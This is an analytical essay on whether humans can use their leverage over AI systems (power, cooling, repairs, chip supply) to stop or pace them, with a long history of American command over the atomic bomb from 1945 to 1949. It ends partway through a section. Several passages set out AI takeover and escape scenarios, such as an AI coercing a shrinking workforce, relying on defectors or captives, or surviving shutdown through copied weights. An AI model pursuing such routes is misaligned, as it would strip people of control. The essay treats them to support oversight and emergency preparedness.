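# Who Can Decide to Use Humanity's Leverage over AI Systems?

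## What leverage do humans hold over AI systems, and what would a custodian of it be?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need human labour to run. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and people make the chips, supply the electricity, maintain the cooling and replace broken parts. This need for human labour, called *physical dependence*, gives humans *leverage*, the ability to stop AI systems, slow them down or set conditions on them by withholding something they need.

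The leverage may not last. If AI systems come to run factories, mines and power stations with robots, they will need people less, and eventually perhaps not at all. The *window* is the period before then in which people can still use their leverage. Using it requires someone who can decide to do so. From 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, that decision belonged to one person, the president. By contrast, companies, utilities and rival states share the means of stopping AI, and no one has authority over all of them.

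### What a running model needs

Electricity has to reach a data centre continuously, and almost all of it turns into heat that pumps and chillers must carry out of the building. An accident in the Netherlands in July 2026 shows how quickly a data centre can overheat when cooling fails. Google Cloud (2026) traced it to a three-millisecond drop in the utility's supply voltage. Breakers tripped on both power feeds, the backup on one of them failed, and the chiller controller went offline, so the chilled-water pumps stopped. Construction work had disabled the redundant cooling. Two hours after the fault, the hall had reached 44°C, above the safe limit for the machines, and engineers went on to shut down everything they could still reach.

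One feed switched to its backup automatically and without interruption, but staff had to put the pumps under manual control, reset breakers and bring the machines back in order. The disruption lasted almost fifteen hours. The machines were business servers and storage rather than AI chips, though AI chips need the same power and cooling and give off more heat in the same space. Google relies on an outside company to run the building, and that company relies on the utility. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* suggests that such accidents are becoming more frequent, although that count would rise with the number of buildings even if each one were as reliable as before.

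Over a month, AI systems need repairs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs (graphics processing units, the main kind of AI chip). Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training a model on up to 16,384 GPUs. One fault can stop a whole training run because the chips work in lockstep. At the largest scale, the network cables alone would cause frequent failures. If each link between a chip and its network switch lasts five years on average (about 43,800 hours), a cluster with 100,000 links will have one break roughly every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, accordingly estimates that a training job on such a cluster would have its first failure in under half an hour.

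These numbers overstate how much the machines depend on human help. Software can handle many faults by restarting the job from its last saved state, and in Lablup's cluster four of twelve sequences of automatic retries got training going again. But restarting does not fix broken hardware. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. On another large training platform, which *SIGMA* (2025) describes, the main limit on repair time was the servicing schedule of the outside firm that maintained the chips.

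If people stopped repairing the machines, a rough calculation suggests that the number still working would decline slowly. If IBM's figure is the share of machines lost each month, between 54% and 78% would still work after a year. Large training runs would suffer first. A model that is only answering questions needs far fewer chips at a time, so it could keep running on the remaining chips as long as the power stayed on.

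Over years, the chips themselves need replacing. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, which is probably too short. Goedecke has collected evidence of longer lives. For example, Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Owners often have a commercial reason to scrap a chip that still works. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more computing per watt, so where power is scarce, an old chip can cost more to run than it earns. An AI system that paid no rent and had no competitor for the electricity wouldn't have that reason, and could keep old chips running for longer.

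AI systems depend on humans most for making new chips. Globaia's *ai chain*, an atlas of the physical supply chain behind AI, maps 109 stages in 15 countries, from raw materials upwards. It marks 32 of them as choke points, stages where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply and can cut off everyone downstream. Engineers learn much of the skill through apprenticeship and experience rather than from manuals, and AI Impacts notes that other organisations have found it hard to copy. AI systems also need power, and grids and substations take much longer to build than computing capacity takes to install. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats this mismatch as a limit on where AI can be built, however much money is available.

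### When would AI stop needing people?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI models can do, uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for AI that no longer depends on people. In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind them, that could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, put up new buildings and find substitutes when a material ran short, as well as keep existing equipment running. It also matters whether AI is already deployed in these jobs. An AI model might be able to run a power station through robots, but if people had kept that job for themselves, the robots might not be there when the people were gone.

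Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives a median estimate of about fifty years, with less than a 10% chance in the next twenty and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*.

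Lee's main reason is that things in the physical world take longer than people expect, even when the technology works. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well and seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't, though the company has grown a lot. Lee thinks humanoid robots have further to go because their hands are much cruder than human hands and because a machine that needs repairs every week can't replace a worker who lasts decades. Even after a convincing prototype, he'd allow another ten to twenty years to reach a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

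Cotra suspects that today's robots are useless mainly because their AI is bad, and only secondarily because their hardware is. If so, the robots that factories already produce by the thousand could become useful with better AI. Cotra also expects companies to automate physical work alongside software, since chip production can't keep up with demand and anyone who relieves the shortage will make a lot of money.

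Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten skills. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on exactly those skills because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work them out by trial and error.

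Lee's delivery robots are good evidence about how fast firms roll out a working machine when people do the engineering and margins are thin, but weaker evidence about the world Cotra assumes, where much more capable AI does the engineering. However, Cotra's forecast requires several hard things to go well at about the same time, and nobody has yet surveyed how far along they are. Cotra would like someone to map how many people the AI supply chain needs now and track the number as it falls. Cotra guesses the current number is tens of millions.

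That number may matter more than the date of full self-sufficiency. Cotra says that weaker milestones will probably be more relevant to policy. An AI system that still needed tens of millions of willing workers across the world would have trouble coercing or persuading them all, while one that needed only a few thousand could get by with a small group of defectors or captives. The workers needn't be skilled. Cotra describes people with cameras on their heads and earpieces, doing whatever the AI directs. Lee doubts that thousands would ever be enough and estimates that such a society would need tens of millions, but he agrees that it could in theory exist a decade or more before robots can do everything people do.

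Human researchers may become dispensable well before electricians do. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" to mean the first point at which machines could make any progress in a field without people. She expects AI research to reach it within a couple of years, if it hasn't already, and the running of chips, factories and power plants to reach it later. So a strike by AI company staff could lose its leverage early, while a refusal to supply power or chips would remain effective for longer.

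Some people are reassured by AI systems' dependence on humans. AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would destroy itself if it killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain, and that practising those skills first would be hard to hide. A reader of the piece objected that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious ways around the obstacles. The argument also covers only extinction. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep control while humans went on doing essential physical jobs for them. People would still be necessary, but they would no longer be free to withhold their work or anything else, so the window for using their leverage would already have closed. Both forecasts are therefore better read as the latest dates by which that window will close.

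### Uses of the leverage

The most urgent use is an emergency shutdown during a *loss of control*, when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't promptly stop it. The hourly needs matter here because cutting the power works at once and cutting the cooling works within hours. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, compared with work on prevention. Even after a shutdown, a model can keep running elsewhere if its weights, the trained numbers that make it up, have been copied to other computers. That risk is one reason for governments to make the weights more secure, as Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

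A halt to training is less drastic. It would stop developers from making more capable models, but hospitals and businesses could keep using the existing models they rely on. Training is also easier to interrupt than everyday use, because it is the activity that most needs a huge number of chips working together.

*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Rationing new chips or power connections would do this, though slowly, because the chips already installed would keep working for years.

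Making inspection a condition of supply works differently, because the supplier keeps supplying. A chip maker or a utility could deliver only if inspectors may see what the customer is training and how. The customer has to come back for repairs, electricity and the next generation of chips, so the supplier can renew the condition each time. But the customer has to believe the supplier would cut it off, and it won't if a rival will sell without requiring inspection.

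### What a custodian would need

A *holder* is any person, company or state that controls one of the means of stopping AI systems. There are many holders. A *custodian* would be a person or body able to use the leverage on everyone's behalf. It would need four things.

A custodian would need physical means, such as control of a power supply or the flow of chips, and recognised authority, so that operators obey its orders and the public accepts them as legitimate. Different people can hold custody, meaning physical possession, and command, meaning the right to decide. Even for the simpler task of keeping data centres running, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) still recommends that Washington create a body to coordinate power, water and data across sectors.

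The third requirement is the ability to act on all the relevant systems. Stopping half the world's AI might be worth doing, but it could also give the lead to whoever runs the other half.

Lastly, a custodian would need enough information to know when to act, and the will to do it. Governments often lack the information. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that a state can keep formal authority over AI in its schools, hospitals and police and still lack the technical capacity to check those systems. Even an organisation with the legal right and physical access to switch a system off might find it hard to do because too many people depend on it, according to Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). That difficulty would presumably grow with use, so the will to act could weaken while the physical means stayed intact.

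A holder can easily have one of these and lack the rest. In November 2025 trading stopped for more than ten hours on the markets of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, because staff and contractors at a data centre in Illinois had failed to follow the procedure for draining cooling towers before a freeze (Bloomberg, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). Those workers had the physical means to halt markets from Tokyo to London, but they had no authority to do so and no wish to. Their reach was also limited to the building. CME could have moved to its backup site near New York, but stayed because it expected a short outage, based on the information it had. A technician who looks after the cooling in an AI data centre is in much the same position.

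The tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess could together stop every large AI system, but none of them can decide that they all will. Their number makes the leverage hard for an AI system to take away and hard for anyone to use. Humanity may therefore hold decisive leverage over AI while no one is able to decide for humanity, and the window for using it could close without anyone having chosen to let it.

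## How unified was American command over the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949?

The American atomic monopoly lasted from July 1945, when the United States tested the first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The power to decide whether to use the bomb passed to the president during this period. When the first bombs fell on Japan, Britain had a right of veto, the secretary of war had approved the attack, and the Army had standing permission to keep dropping bombs as they became ready. President Harry Truman took personal control the day after the second bomb fell, but the government took three more years to put the president's authority in writing.

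Command was also separate from custody. On 13 July 1945, three days before the test, an Army general gave a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory a signed receipt for the plutonium. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), that receipt formally transferred the plutonium from the scientists to the Army. Someone always had to sign for the bombs, and the armed forces and a civilian agency later fought over who should have custody. But for a surprisingly long time, nobody put in writing whether the bombs should be used.

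### The British veto

In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill pooled their countries' atomic research and promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. At the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the joint committee that the British government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan (Bundy and Makins, 1945, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*). He added that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with Truman at their coming conference in Germany.

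The consent rule stayed in force for more than two years after the war. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation", and officials tried to turn it into a new agreement. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how those talks broke down in the spring of 1946. Britain wanted help with its own plutonium reactors. The Americans were reluctant to see such reactors in a country so exposed to attack, and Truman said he had never understood "cooperation" to include plant designs.

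Historians differ slightly on what happened to the veto in the meantime. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, on the website The President and the Bomb, cites a February 1946 draft as evidence that the two countries had already weakened "consent" to "prior consultation". That seems doubtful, since the talks to replace the old agreement ended without producing a new one.

Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the United States and Britain split new uranium ore equally, and it piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Washington reopened negotiations in November 1947, partly to get more ore and partly to tidy up the wartime agreements. The National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952) records that the resulting *modus vivendi* of 7 January 1948 made earlier atomic agreements between the two governments "null and of no effect", with a few exceptions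 unrelated to using the bomb. From then on, the United States also got most of the ore.

For 29 months after Hiroshima, the United States still had a formal duty to get Britain's consent before using the bomb. No occasion arose to test whether a president would honour it. Britain had no bombs of its own and no obvious way to enforce its veto by stopping an American bomber from leaving an American base. Its stock of uranium ore probably gave it more influence than the veto did.

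### The order of 25 July 1945

Handy (1945), in *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*, told General Carl Spaatz, the commander of the Army's strategic air forces, to drop the first "special bomb" on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed. More bombs were to follow on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Thomas Handy was acting Army chief of staff because the chief, George Marshall, was with Truman at the Potsdam conference. Handy cited the approval of Marshall and of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. The order mentioned the president only in a paragraph on publicity, which reserved public discussion of the weapon to Stimson and Truman.

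General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb during the war, had drafted the order. *The President and the Bomb* quotes a memoir in which Groves called Truman's decision "one of noninterference". The Department of Energy's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* takes the more familiar view that Truman, "of course", provided the ultimate authorization.

Both views have some merit. Truman knew about the attack, could have stopped it, and wrote in a private journal on 25 July that the weapon would be used by 10 August. He also exercised some command over the bomb's use by backing Stimson in keeping Kyoto off the target list, a decision Groves resented for years.

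But Truman gave no written approval and seems to have misunderstood parts of the plan. The same journal entry describes the target as "a purely military one", although the order was to attack cities. The day before, Stimson had shown Truman a telegram with the schedule. It listed a bomb "of tested type" for about 6 August and another for about 24 August, but left out the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, a collection of documents with commentary, the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein therefore doubts that Truman expected two bombs in quick succession. The second fell on Nagasaki on 9 August, three days after Hiroshima, and the Army needed no new order to drop it.

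That December Truman told a dinner of journalists that he and Stimson had weighed the decision prayerfully, "but the President had to decide". This describes the system he had by then well, but in July the bombing would go ahead unless he objected.

### The third bomb

The default changed on 10 August. Groves (1945) reported to Marshall that the next bomb was ahead of schedule. Its last components could leave New Mexico on 12 or 13 August, and it would be ready for delivery in the first good weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied by hand on the memo: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President."

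At a cabinet meeting that afternoon, Truman said he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and didn't like the idea of killing "all those kids". Wellerstein cautions that nobody knows exactly when that day Marshall saw the memo, but the note and the diary both indicate that another atomic bomb would now be dropped only if the president ordered it.

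The new rule covered dropping the bomb but not shipping it. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023) recounts from Groves's records that he and Marshall agreed orally to hold a shipment of bomb material until noon on 13 August, to give Japan time to surrender. When noon came with no word from Tokyo, Groves could not reach Stimson or Marshall, and neither he nor Handy thought they had the authority to wait longer. Groves nevertheless told Handy that he was exceeding his instructions and would keep the material in the United States until he could see Marshall.

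The story flatters Groves, who, Wellerstein points out, later tried to take credit for halting the bombings, even though records from the time show him doing all he could to get the next bomb ready. But if the account is even roughly right, the president's order covered only the last step of the operation. The bomb would have gone to the Pacific on its original schedule unless an officer interpreted his instructions broadly enough to stop it.

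Truman was still weighing a third atomic attack on 14 August, hours before the Japanese surrender notice arrived, according to the British cable in the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017).

### A civilian owner

When the war ended, the Army controlled the bombs, the factories and the scientists, and many people in Congress and the laboratories wanted to take them away. The first proposal, the May-Johnson bill, would have let serving officers sit on the governing board of a new atomic agency and run the agency day to day. Opponents called it a military bill, which Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, says was not entirely true. The opponents feared that a military programme would start an arms race without much thought, bypass democracy and make life unpleasant for scientists.

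Congress passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill instead. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons to an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians. A military liaison committee would advise the Commission, and an officer would head its division of military application. The Act also let the president "from time to time" order the Commission to give the armed forces weapons for whatever use he thought national defence required.

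That clause is about deliveries, and nothing in the Act settled who could order a bomb dropped. But the Air Force had to receive a bomb before it could drop one, so a president who controlled deliveries also controlled use in practice.

The Commission took over the atomic programme on 1 January 1947, although the Department of Defense dates the handover of the bombs to the last weeks of 1946. The services kept a joint organisation, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, under Groves to train people to handle and assemble weapons. This training was awkward because even the empty bomb casings were secret, and nobody could look at one without a clearance that involved a full FBI investigation.

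### Thirteen bombs

On 3 April 1947 Truman met the Atomic Energy Commission at the White House and learned that the country had about 13 bombs, all unassembled, and no competent teams to assemble them. The Commission had left the number blank in its written report, and its chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman the figure aloud. According to the Department of Defense, Truman was shocked. He had claimed sole authority over the next bomb 20 months earlier, but apparently had not known how few there were.

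"Thirteen bombs" may overstate the arsenal. Wellerstein describes fissile material for 13 bombs, plus some casings and other parts, and estimates that an attack on the Soviet Union would have taken weeks or longer to launch.

The stockpile grew to 56 bombs in 1948 and 169 in 1949, all in the Commission's custody. Tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 helped by proving designs with considerably more explosive power than the first test bomb. The main limit early that year was the number of people who could assemble bombs. The military had two assembly teams, and planners expected each to finish one bomb every 24 to 36 hours, so 50 bombs would have taken 25 to 38 days. Air Force planners had calculated that a war with the Soviet Union would require 200 bombs.

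### The fight over custody

The armed forces had wanted the bombs back since losing custody of them. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the services could not be ready to use the bombs unless they had "actual custody" of them. The Commission's objections were mostly technical. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, which was probably true at the time.

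The technical case weakened during 1948 as the military trained more people, while the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February strengthened the military case. After the two sides met in New Mexico in May, General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves, drafted a memorandum for the services on "unity of command". He argued that authority over the bomb should run "straight and clean" from the commander in chief to the units that would have to fight. If two authorities shared one function, people might fail to act because they were unsure who was responsible. Nichols concluded that unity of command had to include control of the weapons themselves.

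The people who used the phrase at the time were complaining that command over the bomb was not unified. They took for granted that the president would decide, and objected only to a civilian agency standing between the president and the bombers.

In late June the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July Secretary of Defense James Forrestal and the service secretaries went to the White House to ask for custody of the whole stockpile. Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the meeting, largely from Lilienthal's diary. Forrestal argued that split control invited "mistake, confusion, and failure to act" in a surprise attack, and that crews needed to handle a weapon constantly before they could trust it. He also argued that the military could store bombs closer to where it would need them, and that its experience would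 improve their design.

Lilienthal repeated that only the Commission had the expertise to look after the bombs safely. His main argument, though, was that the bomb raised questions of national policy and that the principle at stake was civilian control. He told Truman that no living man had thought more about those questions.

The military side then weakened its own case. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, compared the bomb to a product that improves once salesmen hear the customers' complaints. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, argued that spending 98% of the atomic budget on weapons made no sense if nobody meant to use them. Truman answered that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He said the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. A week earlier, he had told Forrestal that he didn't want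 "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

Truman turned the request down two days later. In his formal letter, he cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the state of the world. Forrestal came away thinking the reason was more political, and that Truman might reconsider after the November election. But the election can't have been the whole reason, because in April 1949, after winning it, Truman told the Commission's scientific advisers that the question would stay decided for as long as it was up to him.

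Nichols and Forrestal had a point that divided custody was inefficient. In an emergency, the Commission would have had to hand over a complicated device to the military in a hurry. The two organisations didn't much trust each other, and after July both put considerable effort into rehearsing the transfer. But divided custody also protected the president's command, because the Commission held the bombs, the Air Force held the aircraft, and only the president could lawfully bring them together. If the military had held both, Truman's authority would have depended solely on the military obeying his orders.

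It is less clear how much the separation would have restrained a disobedient officer. By 1949 the military was doing most of the Commission's custodial work. According to the Department of Defense, one permanent storage site, Baker, had eleven Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, some 200 of them guards. The Commission had too few staff to run its sites alone and no plan to hire more. Wellerstein concedes that civilian custody would not necessarily have stopped the military from misusing the weapons if it had wanted to. Officers' acceptance of the rule was the main restraint.

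### What NSC-30 settled

That rule was not written down until September 1948. In early 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was planning the force that would carry the bombs, wrote that someone at a very high level, "probably" the president, would choose the times and targets. In May 1948, nearly three years after Marshall's note, Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, to clarify who could authorise an attack. He thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff might do so on their own initiative, or the government might reserve the decision to the president or some other official. The State Department noted that the question had never officially come before it.

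On 16 September 1948, the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of its paper *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, usually called NSC-30. Paragraph 13 gives the decision on using atomic weapons in war to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required", which ruled out the Joint Chiefs making it. Wellerstein describes Truman's approval as tacit and calls NSC-30 the first official document to set down the president's sole authority.

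Royall had also asked whether the United States intended to use the bomb at all, and the Council deliberately left that question open. NSC-30 told the military to plan for atomic war but recommended against deciding whether, when or in what circumstances the country would fight one. It argued that nobody could foresee the conditions of a future war. It also warned that any debate would leak, and that if Soviet officials came to doubt American willingness to use the bomb, they might attack. It left the choice of targets largely to military planners but called for military and political responsibility to be blended, without specifying how.

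NSC-30 also contains no list of people the president should consult and no provision for when nobody can reach him. In June 1952, officials on the National Security Council were still working out how the president could quickly get advice from the State Department, the Pentagon and the Commission.

The legal basis for the president's sole authority also remained weak. No statute directly reserved the decision to use the bomb to the president, although the White House announced in 1950 that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb", and the 1952 study repeated the claim. The closest provision was the clause on deliveries in the 1946 Act. The rest was presidential policy, which a later president could loosen without asking Congress. Dwight Eisenhower did so in 1957, when he authorized field commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain situations.

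### How accurate is "unified command"?

American command over the decision to drop an atomic bomb can fairly be called unified from 10 August 1945. From that day, no American officer could use one without Truman's approval, and none tried. The description fits the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki poorly, because the Army carried them out under an order that Stimson approved, with British consent, and Truman let them go ahead.

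No single body held custody of the bomb throughout this period. Custody passed from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, and by 1949 it belonged to the Commission in law but largely to soldiers in daily practice. Custody could also change without changing who had the authority to use the bomb. By the time Eisenhower left office in 1961, the military held about 90% of a far larger stockpile, but the authority to use it still came from the president.

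American command was formally unified for less than a year, when the president had a monopoly on the bomb, no foreign veto and a written claim to sole command. The British veto lapsed in January 1948, the Council adopted its written rule that September, and the Soviet Union ended the monopoly by testing a bomb on 29 August 1949.

The United States built the bomb before it settled who could decide to use it. Truman took sole control of that decision in a day, out of horror at what two bombs had done, and officials spent years working out the details. He could act that quickly because the military, which held the bombs, already took his orders, as did the Atomic Energy Commission, which held them next. Only Britain had a claim on the decision without answering to him, and it didn't give up that claim until 1948, in a negotiation over uranium.

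## Did having one decision-maker lead the United States to use its monopoly?

Having one decision-maker mostly did not lead the United States to use its monopoly. After August 1945, Truman never ordered another atomic attack, and he never threatened one to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. In 1946 his government offered to give up its bombs if every country accepted international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested its own bomb three years later. Truman's power to decide alone whether to use American bombs did little to help him stop another country from making them.

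### An owner for the world's uranium

In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American policy on international control of atomic energy. The committee passed the job to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who would soon run the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, supplied most of the ideas. They finished in two months. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

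The consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could stop a country from making bombs in secret. They proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still have power stations and research reactors that used fuel from the Authority. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and could take over the plants on theirs.

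This Authority would have had most of what a custodian needs: physical possession of the mines and plants, authority under a treaty, reach into every country that signed, and expert knowledge of the field. But it would have had no way to punish a country that broke the rules. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. They also left open what would happen to the existing bombs, and they put too much faith in "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with another isotope to make it useless for weapons. Other scientists soon pointed out, correctly, that this wouldn't work reliably.

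The consultants were more realistic about the monopoly itself. They wrote in the chapter on the transition, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that it could not last and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. International control would probably end it sooner, since the United States would have to share knowledge and eventually plants. They thought this was worthwhile because the country would be giving up a temporary advantage for possibly longer-lasting protection from surprise attack.

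The order of the steps mattered because it favored the United States. The Authority would begin by surveying and taking control of raw materials, while governments would negotiate when the United States had to hand over its bombs and factories. Some of those factories would stay on American soil throughout. The consultants noted that if the scheme collapsed halfway, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", an argument more likely to persuade Congress than Moscow.

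### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the plan. Baruch kept the Authority in the plan but returned mining and refining to private companies, and he added penalties for violations. In his speech to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that none of the five great powers should be able to veto it. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for a long debate. Under the plan, the United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the whole system was working.

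*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode can teach about governing new technologies, argues that Baruch was wrong to insist on removing the veto over penalties. If inspectors caught a great power building bombs, the paper argues, the only penalty that mattered would be war, and other countries could go to war without a United Nations vote. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all objected to Baruch's insistence at the time. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, so he had little room to compromise.

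Five days later, the Soviet Union replied with Gromyko's (1946) *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, which proposed banning atomic weapons outright. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violations under their own laws. The great powers would keep their veto, and governments would discuss later how to check compliance.

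Under Baruch's plan the United States would disarm last, and under Gromyko's it would disarm first, so each side wanted the other to take the early risk. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe count this early survey of Soviet resources as a central element of Baruch's plan, but he inherited it from Lilienthal's consultants, who had made raw materials the Authority's first job.

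The Department of Energy describes the next six months as a debate in name only, with neither side showing any inclination to move. Soviet records, however, show slight movement on the Soviet side. In October a scientist in the Soviet delegation complained that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin agreed to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts from his papers. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin had also been running a crash programme to build a bomb since August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

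At the end of December the United Nations commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council. Talks continued into 1948 with little hope of agreement.

### A divided government

Truman had sole command of the bomb throughout these negotiations, yet American policy on international control was disorganized. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress. Groves tried to replace the committee's consultants with his own advisers, and the State Department later tried to replace Baruch's advisers with its own. Vannevar Bush, who had led the government's wartime research, wrote in November 1945 that he had "never participated in anything that was so completely unorganized".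 Truman chose Baruch largely because conservatives in Congress liked him, and let him make policy as well as present it. Baruch, who refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, then brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy, and Truman soon regretted appointing him.

Part of the explanation is that Truman could order an attack alone, but he needed the Senate to approve any treaty that traded the bombs away, so he could not use the monopoly as a bargaining chip on his own authority. Baruch told the United Nations that any American commitment was subject to "our constitutional processes".

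A better-organised government would probably have failed to reach an agreement too. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for failure without the infighting. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed targets for American bombers, so Moscow saw it as a threat to its survival. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because it made up for a shrinking army in Europe. Others expected to stay ahead in any arms race and didn't see why they should give up much to avoid one. Stalin seems not to have feared an arms race either. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine agreement only if history had gone very differently, for instance if Stalin had died in autumn 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating.

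Stalin controlled Soviet atomic policy more tightly than Truman controlled American policy, and Stalin's diplomats had almost no freedom to negotiate. The two countries reached no agreement in 1946, which suggests that having one decision-maker on each side was not enough to produce one.

### Berlin

The most serious crisis of the monopoly began in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Europe, the same type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he meant Soviet leaders to notice. But these planes lacked the modifications needed to drop atomic bombs. American and British aircraft flew food and coal into the city until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

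The monopoly did not deter the blockade. It may have helped to deter something worse, such as an attack on the airlift, but American military planners already believed that Stalin wanted to avoid a war, and the bomb was only one of his reasons. Truman wanted only to stay in Berlin and get the roads reopened. He did not use the display of bombers to demand anything about the Soviet atomic programme, which was then fourteen months from its first test.

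### Why Truman held back

Several American generals, some newspaper columnists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed war, or the threat of war, to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Historians offer four main explanations for why Truman did not try force, and sole command bears on each differently.

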